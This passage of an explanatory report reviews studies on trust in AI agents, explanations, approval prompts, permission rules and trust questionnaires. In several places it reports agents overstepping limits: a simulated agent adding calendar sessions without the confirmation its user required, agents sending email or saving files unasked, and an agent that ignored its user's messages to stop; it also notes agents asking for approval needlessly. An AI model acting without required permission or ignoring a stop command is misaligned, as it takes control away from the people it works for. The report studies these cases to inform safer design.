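In a smaller experiment, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared an explanation of a plan with a chance to revise it. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners, in random order. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and half their plans were wrong. One of these three came with explanations, and another let people choose a line of the plan and have the model rewrite the plan from there.

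People accepted or rejected each plan and rated their trust from 1 to 7. They judged an average of 1.52 of the two plans correctly with the basic language-model planner and 1.76 with explanations, a statistically significant gain. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. That would be encouraging, because people would be judging plans better without simply trusting the planner more.

But the comparison favored the explanations, because Chen and colleagues wrote them and stated in each one whether the plan was correct. For example, they might write that a plan was wrong because the robot never moved the fourth ball. People given explanations read this verdict before deciding whether to accept the plan, while people using the basic planner decided before they learned the answer. The experiment shows that people mostly use a correct verdict when they are given one, though even then they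 misjudged about one plan in eight. A language model that produced a faulty plan might also write an explanation that supports it.

With the chance to revise, average trust was 4.45 after the revision, compared with 3.85 for the basic planner once people had learned whether its plans were correct. People also judged slightly fewer plans correctly, 1.38 out of two, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and examine it less carefully. With 30 participants, this is only a hypothesis, but it would fit the forecasting experiments, in which people who could adjust a model's predictions became more confident without becoming more accurate.

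The reliability of the plans mattered much more. Trust in the search program rose from 5.68 to 6.27 after people learned that its plans were correct, while trust in the basic language-model planner stayed below 4.

### How much to explain

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations that answer "why did you do this instead of that?" These are shorter than complete explanations, which can include much that doesn't answer the user's question. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, so software can derive an explanation from the same structure that produced the action. A language model's stated reasons, by contrast, may not reflect what produced its action.

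In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of borrowing one, the only two relevant parts are that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

Winikoff randomly assigned people to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and analysed 104 people's answers. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each, and rated their trust from 1 to 5. With contrastive explanations, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, it was between 3.0 and 3.2 for both. This difference was statistically significant for each system, but trust with either kind of explanation did not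 differ significantly from trust with no explanation, for which the medians were 3.33 and 3.5.

In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that explanations can reduce trust if they are too long or complex. Contrastive explanations help only if they address the alternative the user has in mind. In one situation, the contrastive explanation compared two ways of flipping a pancake but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, and people preferred the full explanation.

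Both systems in the experiment were assumed to be trustworthy, so more trust counted as a good result. The experiment can't show whether a contrastive explanation would also have made people trust a faulty system more.

*The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025) varied how much people learned about a system in general. Ninety people played the chief executive of a toy company and forecast demand for a new product in four regions. For each region, they had estimates from a product manager and from a data scientist's algorithm, such as 70,000 and 50,000 units. They reported how much weight they had given each source.

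People who knew only that the data scientist used an algorithm gave it an average weight of 47%. A short account of how it worked raised this to 60%, and a detailed account with examples to 59%. Pinzger interprets this as reliance rising with information up to a threshold. The evidence for a threshold is weak, because the difference between the two accounts could easily be chance (p = .937). In an earlier experiment, with 196 people in its main analysis, disclosure had almost no effect. The average weight was 57% with it and 56% without. The graphs in the bicycle-rental experiment had no clear effect either.

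Even if disclosure increases reliance, Pinzger's experiments can't show whether the increase was justified. The forecasts concerned an imaginary product, so neither estimate could be right or wrong, and participants had no record of the algorithm's accuracy. A description of its method gave them a reason to find it credible, but they couldn't check any particular forecast.

### When an explanation helps

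The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were an exception to the general pattern. When the AI misjudged a book review, people who saw both its confidence and an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people working alone judged correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned the right answer after each review, noticed these obvious mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

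This suggests that explanations are most useful when people can judge the answer themselves or check the reason against something other than the agent's account. The student can compare "Friday" with the syllabus. Someone booking a flight might ask why the agent didn't choose the cheapest fare, learn that the cheapest flight lands after their meeting starts, and confirm this in a calendar. In the currency task, the user could compare the plan only with the request, and the plan appeared to match it.

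An explanation can reassure people even if they never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing an explanation is available can make people feel that they understand an algorithm. This false sense of understanding can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A "Why?" button beside an approval prompt might therefore make users more willing to approve actions without helping them decide which ones to approve.

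The effect of an explanation that only reassures users depends on how accurate the agent is without supervision. In the earlier email illustration, the user of an agent that was right 98% of the time lost an average of 0.22 minutes per unchecked message. Suppose an explanation leads this user to approve ten more messages in every hundred without checking them, and these are no more likely to be correct than the rest. The user loses 2.2 minutes. If all ten were correct, the user would gain ten minutes. With an agent that was right 99% of the time, the user would gain 3.9 minutes even by approving ten more messages indiscriminately. An experiment that uses a very accurate system can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it only increases acceptance.

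Some designs give users more information for checking the AI. Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. He and colleagues suggest displaying the agent's expected action beside each step of a plan. In the currency task, this would have shown a single trade beside a step that called for two, so a user could have seen the mismatch before any money moved.

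## Choosing which actions need approval

An agent that paused before every step would give users many chances to catch a mistake like the one in the currency task, but it would save them little time. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, screening by an AI model, which users can't always control. A designer who wants something in between has to decide which actions need approval. Most of the evidence on this comes from what people say or choose after using an agent, reading about one or supervising a simulated one.

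### High stakes and irreversible actions

Pochampally and colleagues chose the five tasks in their OpenClaw study to differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. The documents were synthetic and the email went to a test account. After each task, the 20 students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5, and the table shows the averages. "Foresight" is how well students understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. "Ask first" is how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and "check" is how much they wanted to verify the result themselves.

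| Task | Success | Trust | Supervision needed | Usefulness | Foresight | Ask first | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
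| Check a graded submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Students wanted the agent to ask before acting significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with the deadline, the internships or the submission. The ratings for supervision, foresight and checking did not differ significantly between tasks.

The submission check was meant to be the high-stakes task, because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong version of a graded assignment. But people's wish for approval was weakest for this task, at 2.40, and trust was 3.80, so stakes alone don't explain where people want a pause. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve an action when they can't reverse it and other people will see it.

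The study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of other people seeing it, because the email had both properties. A better test would include actions with only one of them, such as permanently deleting a private file, which nobody else sees, or changing a shared calendar, which colleagues see but the user can undo.

The submission check is also an imperfect comparison. Pochampally and colleagues classed it as irreversible, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. Students may have been more comfortable with an agent that advised them than with one that acted. The email also had the lowest success rating, so poorer work may explain some of the lower trust. The fixed order of the tasks may also have affected the results.

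Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) give some support to the idea that reversibility matters. Practitioners' permission decisions depended on the scope and risk of an action. They also cared whether they could undo it, whether it matched what they wanted, and whether they could work out afterwards what happened.

### Good work without permission

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction to the email "delegation regret", which people feel when an agent does a job competently but takes a step they would not have authorised. Better output wouldn't remove it, because the user already accepts the work. A clearer account of what happened wouldn't help much either, because the user already knows what the agent did and objects to it.

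Asking for a task doesn't seem to authorise every step of it, since the students' task included sending the email. Some students also had regrets in the scheduling task, where eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder. A user can easily delete a file, and one student complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. A short notice would have dealt with that complaint without an approval prompt.

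At the end, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews before actions, 13 for stronger confirmation prompts and 13 for better security guarantees. The students gave an average rating of 4.45 out of 5 to a statement that they would use the agent in future "with right safeguards". Nobody refused to use it, though nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks.

These answers are stated wishes and don't measure the effect of any guardrail, because every student used the same version of OpenClaw. It is also easy to agree with the phrase "right safeguards", because each person can imagine whatever would satisfy them.

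*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) kept an agent's results correct but varied whether it respected its user's wishes. Proactive agents start work that nobody has requested. Thirty students and professionals read simulated logs of such agents and imagined being the user. In one log, the user of a language-learning agent tells it always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2 it asks first. On Day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports it afterward. The session is useful and doesn't conflict with anything.

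Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on Days 2, 4 and 7 of each simulated week. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent did the reverse. Some participants saw an agent comply, overstep and then comply again. Their average trust was 4.43 at the start and 3.43 at the end, even though they rated the agent's final action as appropriate (4.71). Each participant read only one log with mixed behaviour, so these two trust averages and the appropriateness rating probably come from a small part of the group.

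Participants also trusted an agent less when it kept seeking approval after the user had told it to go ahead, but they were more forgiving of unnecessary questions than of unauthorised actions. Oh and colleagues made them choose between an agent that followed the user's wishes about approval but left out a detail and one that ignored those wishes but got everything right. When the user had required approval, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that asked, even though its proposal was incomplete. When the user had fully delegated the task, only 15.0% went to the agent that acted as instructed but left something out. The rest went to the agent that asked needlessly but got everything right.

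This suggests that an agent unsure of its user's wishes should ask. The preference may be partly about the missing detail, though, since a user can correct a proposal before it takes effect but has to repair a completed action. Participants spent less than about an hour reading logs and never had their own work interrupted. People who had to answer the unnecessary questions might be less patient.

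### Dividing a task into actions

How willing people are to hand over a task is weak evidence of where the agent should pause within it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI, using 45 scenarios, five from each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, giving 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

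Average answers ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 more points of desired automation, after adjustment for the other factors. People also wanted more automation if they:

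- wanted the AI to take the lead when working with a person (0.20 per point)
- had already used AI for that task (0.16)
- expected it to save them money (0.07 per point).

People who worried more that life would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less automation (−0.08 per point). Privacy concern had no detectable association with desired automation once the model included the other factors. All of these are correlations between answers to one questionnaire about imagined agents, so they don't show that increasing someone's trust would lead them to delegate more.

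Communication had the largest share of people who wanted to hand over everything, at 25.3%. Three of the five communication scenarios (drafting messages, translating and summarising conversations) don't commit the user to anything, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the students' reaction to the email. Scheduling an appointment does commit the user, and the comments on it show why a task needs dividing into steps. In 76.8% of those comments, people asked the AI to carry out the task itself. One survey participant wanted the AI to find and coordinate times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". With a single permission for scheduling, the agent would either interrupt this person during the search or commit them without asking.

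In many comments, people wanted the AI to do extensive work but wanted the final say themselves. The comments don't show how common this wish is. Only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable comments explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what the AI did, but the share of people who want this could be much higher, because the question was about how the AI should perform the task and didn't mention approval. The question also went only to people who wanted the AI to do at least a little.

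### How often to pause in a long task

Some tasks consist of many small actions that wouldn't individually justify an approval prompt, but an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) built a model that places checks to minimise the total time a task takes. When a check reveals a mistake, the user looks back through the steps since the last check, finds the first wrong one and corrects it, and the agent redoes the work from there. More frequent checks take more time but leave fewer steps to search and redo.

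A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils all the later ones. Step m then needs redoing unless the first m steps were all right, so the expected number of steps to redo after a run of n steps is

R(n) = (1 − p) + (1 − p²) + … + (1 − pⁿ).

For their shopping task, Zhou and colleagues assumed eight steps of 20 seconds each and p = 0.875. With one check at the end, the agent redoes 3.4 steps on average, which takes 68 seconds. With another check after step four, it redoes 2.2 steps, which takes 44 seconds. The extra check is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 24 seconds, assuming the agent gets the steps right the second time. It also shortens the search for the mistake, which this calculation ignores. With p = 0.99, the extra check saves only 3 seconds of repeated work.

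In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. With these checks, tasks took about 29% less time when the mistake came early, but 4.5% more when it came late. Every run in this comparison contained a mistake, so the average saving would be smaller for an agent that often made none.

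Only time matters in the model, so a wrong payment is no worse than a wrong click that takes as long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Deciding in advance or asking each time

A user could avoid many prompts by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw prompts only for the ten actions that an AI model had flagged. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something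 and accessing private information.

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 133 of the 199 prompts about actions that nobody had requested. Overall, they blocked 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every action. Some people in the third group joined in later recruitment without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

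Some approvals were reasonable. All 31 people in the third group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and many users would welcome that call. The approvals also had no real consequences. But "never" would have been a better rule for private information, since it would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask", which was understandable because they didn't know which actions were coming.

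Yan proposes narrower rules to reduce the number of prompts. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the agent could suggest allowing messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicted people's data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That may be good enough to suggest a rule for the user to confirm, but it would be a poor basis for approving payments automatically, because about one prediction in seven was wrong.

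### A permission table for an office agent

The model of deployment in the first section gives a simple test for a single prompt. Asking saves time on average if

(1 − p)dL > c

where, as before, p is the chance that the action is right, d the catch rate, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of the prompt, with both measured in time.

The table applies this to an imaginary office agent that takes 100 actions a day and gets 98% of each kind right. Assuming that prompts catch half of the mistakes, a prompt saves 1% of L on average. The losses are invented: half a minute for a bad search, two minutes for a bad file edit, an hour for a bad email, five hours for a bad payment and five minutes for a wrongly deleted file that the user can restore. In Yan's experiment, people took 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, so the table allows 8 seconds for a simple prompt. It allows 20 seconds for reading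 an email and 30 for checking a payment.

| Action | Rule | Reason | Average saving and cost of one prompt | Interruptions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (60 a day) | Allow in the folders the task needs, and log what the agent opens | A bad search wastes little time, but the agent has no need to read unrelated private files | Saves 0.3 s, takes 8 s | None |
| Write file (20) | Allow in the project folder, keep old versions and notify the user | The user can restore the old version, and a notice avoids surprise | Saves 1.2 s, takes 8 s | None |
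| Send (10) | Show the full message and recipients, then wait for approval | Other people see the message and the user can't recall it | Saves 36 s, takes 20 s | 10, taking 200 s |
| Pay (2) | Show the payee and amount, then wait for approval; block payments above a fixed limit | The user may not get the money back | Saves 180 s, takes 30 s | 2, taking 60 s |
| Delete (8) | Allow moving files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days; never allow permanent deletion | The user can restore a file from the bin | Saves 3 s, takes 8 s | None |

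Under these rules, the agent interrupts the user 12 times a day, for a total of 4 minutes 20 seconds. Asking about all 100 actions would take about 16 minutes. The agent would also have to follow any company policy on approving payments.

The rule for sending emails is the most sensitive to the assumptions. If each prompt takes 20 seconds, the rule saves time only if users catch at least 28% of the wrong emails, and they may catch fewer as approval fatigue sets in. If the agent got 99.5% of emails right, a prompt would save only 9 seconds on average, less than the 20 it takes, so dropping it would save time.

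But the calculation includes only mistakes, and the students objected to an email that most of them thought was good. Delegation regret is a reason to keep the approval prompt until the user chooses to relax that requirement, perhaps for messages to one colleague. If the agent relaxed it on its own, Oh and colleagues' results suggest that it could lose the user's trust even if every email was correct.

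The rules should depend on what an action does, since the same command can have different effects. Saving a file in a folder shared with a client lets the client see it, so the agent should treat it like sending the file. Overwriting a file can destroy as much as deleting it, so the table requires old versions to be kept. Sorting actions by their effects is difficult to automate. Yan had a language model classify 120 agent tools from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. For permanent deletion, it would be safer to give the agent an account that can't do it.

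## Choosing the questions: trust, willingness and behaviour

A company that adopts rules like these may want to know whether they make its staff more ready to use the agent. It could ask staff how much they trust the agent or what they would let it do, and it could record which tasks they actually give it. The results can differ, because someone may trust an agent to write good emails but still refuse to let it send any, while a colleague with a full inbox may let it send everything without trusting it much.

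### What the trust questionnaires contain

The most widely used questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for research on automation. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and the other seven mostly express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 1 becomes a 7, then average all 12.

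The questionnaire is popular, but it was poorly validated when it was developed. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of such questionnaires, judged in *Trust in Automation* (2025) that the original paper met only 6 of their 13 criteria. The paper did not define trust and reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues tested a list of words and later turned them into statements, but they may never have tested the statements.

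Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, did test them, with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, for example by saying the sky was brown. Trust ratings were much higher when the AI performed well, as they should be. But a single score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though one common measure of fit still missed its target. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted the AI more usually, but not always, distrusted it less. A user might well think an agent is competent and still be wary of giving it a password.

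Twelve statements are too many to answer after every task. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), Australian researchers cut them to three, which cover how confident people feel in the AI, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it.

In two experiments with 362 people, participants read about a virtual assistant and answered either the full questionnaire or the short one. On both versions, they gave the assistant higher scores when it performed well than when it performed badly, and when it acted with integrity than when it did not. Scores on both versions also predicted whether people said they would follow its recommendations. The short version can therefore detect a breach of integrity, such as sending an email without permission. But none of its three statements mentions integrity, so researchers can't tell from a low score whether people doubt the agent's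 skill or its respect for their wishes.

Longer questionnaires can measure different kinds of trust separately. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a 16-item questionnaire that distinguishes trust in a robot's performance from moral trust. People can skip any item they think makes no sense for a machine. Körber's 19-item questionnaire, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has separate parts for reliability, understanding, familiarity, general trust and the developers' intentions. The last part is useful for agents because a user may think the software works well and still doubt the company that runs it.

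Many researchers ask a single question instead. Kohn and colleagues found that custom scales, often with only one item, were the most common way of measuring trust in automation. In Winikoff's experiment on explanations, participants rated the statement "I trust the autonomous system" after each situation and answered a longer trust questionnaire after every third one. He converted both measures to a 10-point scale and found that they differed by at least 2 points for 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks. He excluded those 27 as inconsistent, though some may have answered carefully, since the questions differed and came at slightly different times. A single item may be good enough for a group average, but it is unreliable for deciding whether a particular user trusts an agent too much.

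| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers | Designed for or tested on | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | Trust and distrust | Videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car | "The system" may or may not include the controls |
| Short form | 3 | Confidence, reliability and general trust | Written accounts of a virtual assistant | Can't separate skill from integrity |
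| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 | Performance and moral trust | Robots | Moral items may seem odd for software |
| Körber | 19 | Reliability, understanding, familiarity, trust and developers | Automation | An overall average counts familiarity as trust |
| Single item | 1 | Whatever the question asks | Usually one study | Unreliable for individuals |

None of these tests involved an agent handling participants' own email or files. A newer scale, the PT-LLM-8, measures how trustworthy people think language models are. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* suggests that the scale could help examine whether technical safeguards are reflected in users' perceptions. A higher score would show that the safeguards had reassured people, but not whether the safeguards had prevented any mistakes.

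### How wording and order can raise a score

*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original Jian questionnaire was skewed towards positive ratings. At least 100 reports had used it unaltered. However, *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on a tool that warns of hazardous weather in aviation, found no notable skew in the scores, and the group with basic support averaged 4.02, almost exactly the midpoint.

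The wording suggests one way a skew could arise. Some of the distrust statements are harsh, such as "The system is deceptive". A person with no reason to suspect an email agent of deceit might rate all five at 1, then give the seven trust statements a lukewarm 4. Reversing the first five turns them into 7s, and the overall average is

(5 × 7 + 7 × 4) / 12 = 5.25.

That looks like fairly high trust, though the person expressed only moderate trust. Separate scores of 4 for trust and 1 for distrust would describe the answers better.

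The order of the statements may matter too. In the original, people respond to five unfavourable statements before the first favourable one, and rejecting several in a row could make them more generous. Randomising the order would let researchers check whether it changes the scores.

The twelfth statement, "I am familiar with the system", can raise the score even if trust hasn't changed. Anyone who has just used an agent for the first time should rate this statement higher than before. If that rating rises from 1 to 7 and nothing else changes, the 12-item average goes up by 0.5, and the average of the seven trust items by 0.86. Researchers who want to know whether a demonstration increased trust should report this item separately.

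However, researchers should be careful about other changes to the statements. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter them, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even small changes can affect how people respond, so researchers should print their exact wording and not assume that earlier validation still applies.

### What a high score means

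A trust score of 5 out of 7 does not show whether someone trusts an agent too much. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranges for interpreting scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has nine items, rated from 1 to 5, on competence, benevolence, risk, and legal and technical protection. It labels an average of 2.30 or less "undertrust", 2.31 to 3.60 "adequate" and 3.61 or more "overtrust".

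The ranges come from online surveys of 711 people about police face recognition and 227 people about paying by face recognition. Participants watched a short video, filled in the questionnaire and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Beltrão and colleagues merged neighbouring descriptions until they had four groups whose scores differed significantly in both studies. In the larger study, the average score was 1.98 in the least trusting group and 3.68 in the most trusting one. The researchers treated being in the top group as a sign of overtrust, reasoning that people should seldom trust a technology completely.

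The surveys did not measure how well the face recognition worked, so the ranges can't identify overtrust in the sense of trust that exceeds reliability. A score of 3.7 could be too high for one agent and too low for another. Beltrão and colleagues say the ranges are a starting point for interpretation and may not apply to other technologies.

For an agent with guardrails, a sensible judgement could even be classed as "overtrust" under these ranges. Suppose a user gives 4 to the seven favourable items and to both statements about risk. Reversing the risk ratings turns them into 2s, and the average is 3.56, or "adequate". The company then adds a working undo button, and the user lowers both risk ratings to 3. The average rises to 3.78, which counts as "overtrust", although the user has only noticed that mistakes are now easier to repair.

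### Trust and the choice to delegate

In the study of video questions by Chiatti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, 56 participants each judged seven answers, for a total of 392 trials. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were 14.97 times as high (95% confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). For someone with a 10% chance of choosing full delegation, that would raise the chance to about 62%, which is about six times as likely, not 15.

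Even so, high trust seldom led to full delegation. The table gives the choices at each level of trust.

| Trust rating | Trials | Reject the AI's help | Use it and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Of the 217 trials with a rating of 3 or 4, people chose to check the AI's work in 146 and rejected its help in 26, which together make up the 79.3% mentioned earlier. A company that treated these ratings as readiness to delegate would have been wrong in about four out of five trials.

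Participants only stated what they would choose, so checking took no effort, and real users might check less often. Participants also rated their trust immediately before choosing, and a wish to be consistent may have strengthened the link between the two answers. They were already used to AI, so the results may not hold for beginners.

Chiatti and colleagues also gave half the participants an editable graph of the people, objects and actions in each video. The odds of choosing stronger delegation were about 81 times as high with the graph, but the confidence interval ran from 21 to 313. Dividing participants by interface and recruitment period left eight groups of 3 to 11 people, and the study did not use simple random assignment. Chiatti and colleagues therefore treat this result as exploratory. The graph may have made people more willing to delegate, but the size of the effect is very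 uncertain, and the study found no reliable evidence that the graph made people's delegation match their trust more closely.

Intended delegation also grew as the session went on, while trust showed no such trend. Participants may have become comfortable with the system or tired. In either case, a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

The link between trust and behaviour may be weaker still when people have real work to do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators do four tasks at once in a simulator, with automation available for each. Trust scores on the Jian questionnaire did not predict whether the aviators switched the automation on, followed its prompts or left it running. The type of task did predict their use of automation, as they handed over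 tracking and resource management more readily than the other two tasks. With 17 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust, but its result is a good reason to record behaviour as well as opinions.

Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what a user hands over to an agent, how they check its work and whether they take back control. For example, an email program could log which messages the agent sent on its own, which drafts the user opened or edited, and which they cancelled.

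### Trust in the agent and trust in its controls

Most trust questionnaires ask about "the system". If an agent shows every email for approval, some people will rate the agent alone and others will rate the agent together with the approval screen. Suppose two users each expect two bad emails in every hundred to reach someone:

- Ana thinks the agent gets 2% of emails wrong and that the approval screen catches none of the errors.
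- Ben thinks the agent gets 20% wrong and that the screen catches 90% of them.

Ana and Ben may give the same answer to "I can trust the system", but they would react differently to a change in the controls. Without the screen, Ana would still expect two bad emails and Ben would expect 20. If both saw the screen miss an obvious mistake in a demonstration, Ben would have far more reason to stop using the agent.

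If a guardrail makes people more willing to deploy an agent, separate questions also help to explain why. People may believe that the agent makes fewer mistakes, or only that they can stop more of them. A combined score would rise in either case. The first belief would be unfounded if the company had added an approval screen without changing the agent.

A control can also fail because the user doesn't notice the mistake, or because the control doesn't work when the user tries it, as Summer Yue found when her agent ignored her messages telling it to stop. An approval screen depends mainly on the user noticing mistakes, so a question about it should cover the user as well as the software. For a stop button, researchers should also ask whether people expect the agent to halt when they press it.

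### Sample questions for an email agent

These questions are about an agent that can search an inbox and write, send and delete emails. It shows each email for approval before sending it.

1. Trust in the agent: "Suppose the agent sent your emails without showing them to you first. How confident are you that it would send the right message to the right people?" (1 = not at all, 7 = completely)
2. Trust in the control: "Suppose the agent has written an email with a serious mistake in it. How confident are you that you would use the approval screen to stop it?" (1 = not at all, 7 = completely)
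3. Expected error rate: "Of the next 100 emails the agent writes for you, how many would contain a serious mistake?" (0 to 100)
4. Willingness by type of action: "What may the agent do in your account?" People choose "never", "only after I approve", "do it and tell me" or "do it without telling me" for each of six actions: searching the inbox, drafting a reply, emailing a colleague, emailing a customer, archiving a message and permanently deleting one.
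5. A choice with a real consequence: "Ten emails need a reply. You can write the replies yourself, check the agent's drafts, or let the agent send them now. You have a $5 bonus and lose 50 cents for each reply with a serious mistake. You can leave as soon as all the replies have gone."

The wording is new, so researchers should test it before relying on it. They could add the three statements from the short form to the first question, with an instruction to rate the agent as if nobody checked its work.

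The third question asks for a number because people use rating scales differently. If two people both answer 6 out of 7 to the first question, one might expect one serious mistake and the other ten. A follow-up could ask how many of those mistakes they would catch. Someone who expects four mistakes and thinks they would catch three expects to catch 75% of them. Using the figures from the earlier email example, this person should expect to save 0.31 minutes per email with the approval screen and lose 1.44 minutes without it. If they still let the agent send everything unchecked, they may dislike checking more than the calculation assumes, or they may not have meant the numbers they gave.

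Answers to the fourth question should be kept separate for each action, because an average would give similar scores to someone who lets the agent search freely but never send and someone who wants to approve everything. The four options also distinguish approval beforehand from notice afterwards, which the single "use it and check" option in the Milan study did not.

The fifth question measures delegation only if the researchers carry out the participant's choice. The replies can go to addresses that the researchers control, so that mistakes cost the participant money but embarrass nobody. If checking the ten emails takes five minutes, someone who expects two serious mistakes and thinks they would catch both must decide whether saving a dollar is worth five minutes. The software should also record how long people spend on each draft, because someone who approves ten emails in ten seconds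 has in effect let the agent send them.

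## Running the survey before and after people use the agent

If a company asks its staff questions like these before and after an hour-long demonstration of the agent and its approval screen, even a genuine rise in trust may have nothing to do with the screen. To measure the screen's effect, the company needs a second group that spends the same hour with the agent but never sees the screen.

### The order of events

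Before using the agent, everyone reads the same short, neutral description of it and answers the baseline questions. These can cover trust in the agent and how many mistakes people expect it to make, but not controls such as an approval screen. Asking people whether they would use an approval screen to stop a bad email tells them that one exists, and some participants will never see it.

The baseline survey is also the time to ask how readily people trust machines in general, because using a system can change their answers. Chen and colleagues measured this with six statements, at the start and after each session with a planner. After using the search program whose plans were always correct, people agreed more strongly with two of the statements than they had at the start.

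Next, software assigns each person at random to a version of the agent. Colleagues who sit together may compare versions, so a company may prefer to assign whole teams. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, recommend assigning whole classes in school experiments but warn that the analysis must then compare class averages rather than individual pupils. A trial with two teams of 50 people therefore has only two observations for this analysis.

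The exposure, a demonstration or period of use, comes between the two surveys. Everyone gets the same tasks, the same amount of time and an agent that makes the same mistakes. Afterwards they answer the baseline questions again, with the same wording, order and scale, followed by any new questions about the control. Some weeks later, after using the agent in their ordinary work, they answer the questions a third time.

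### Why a rise in one group proves little

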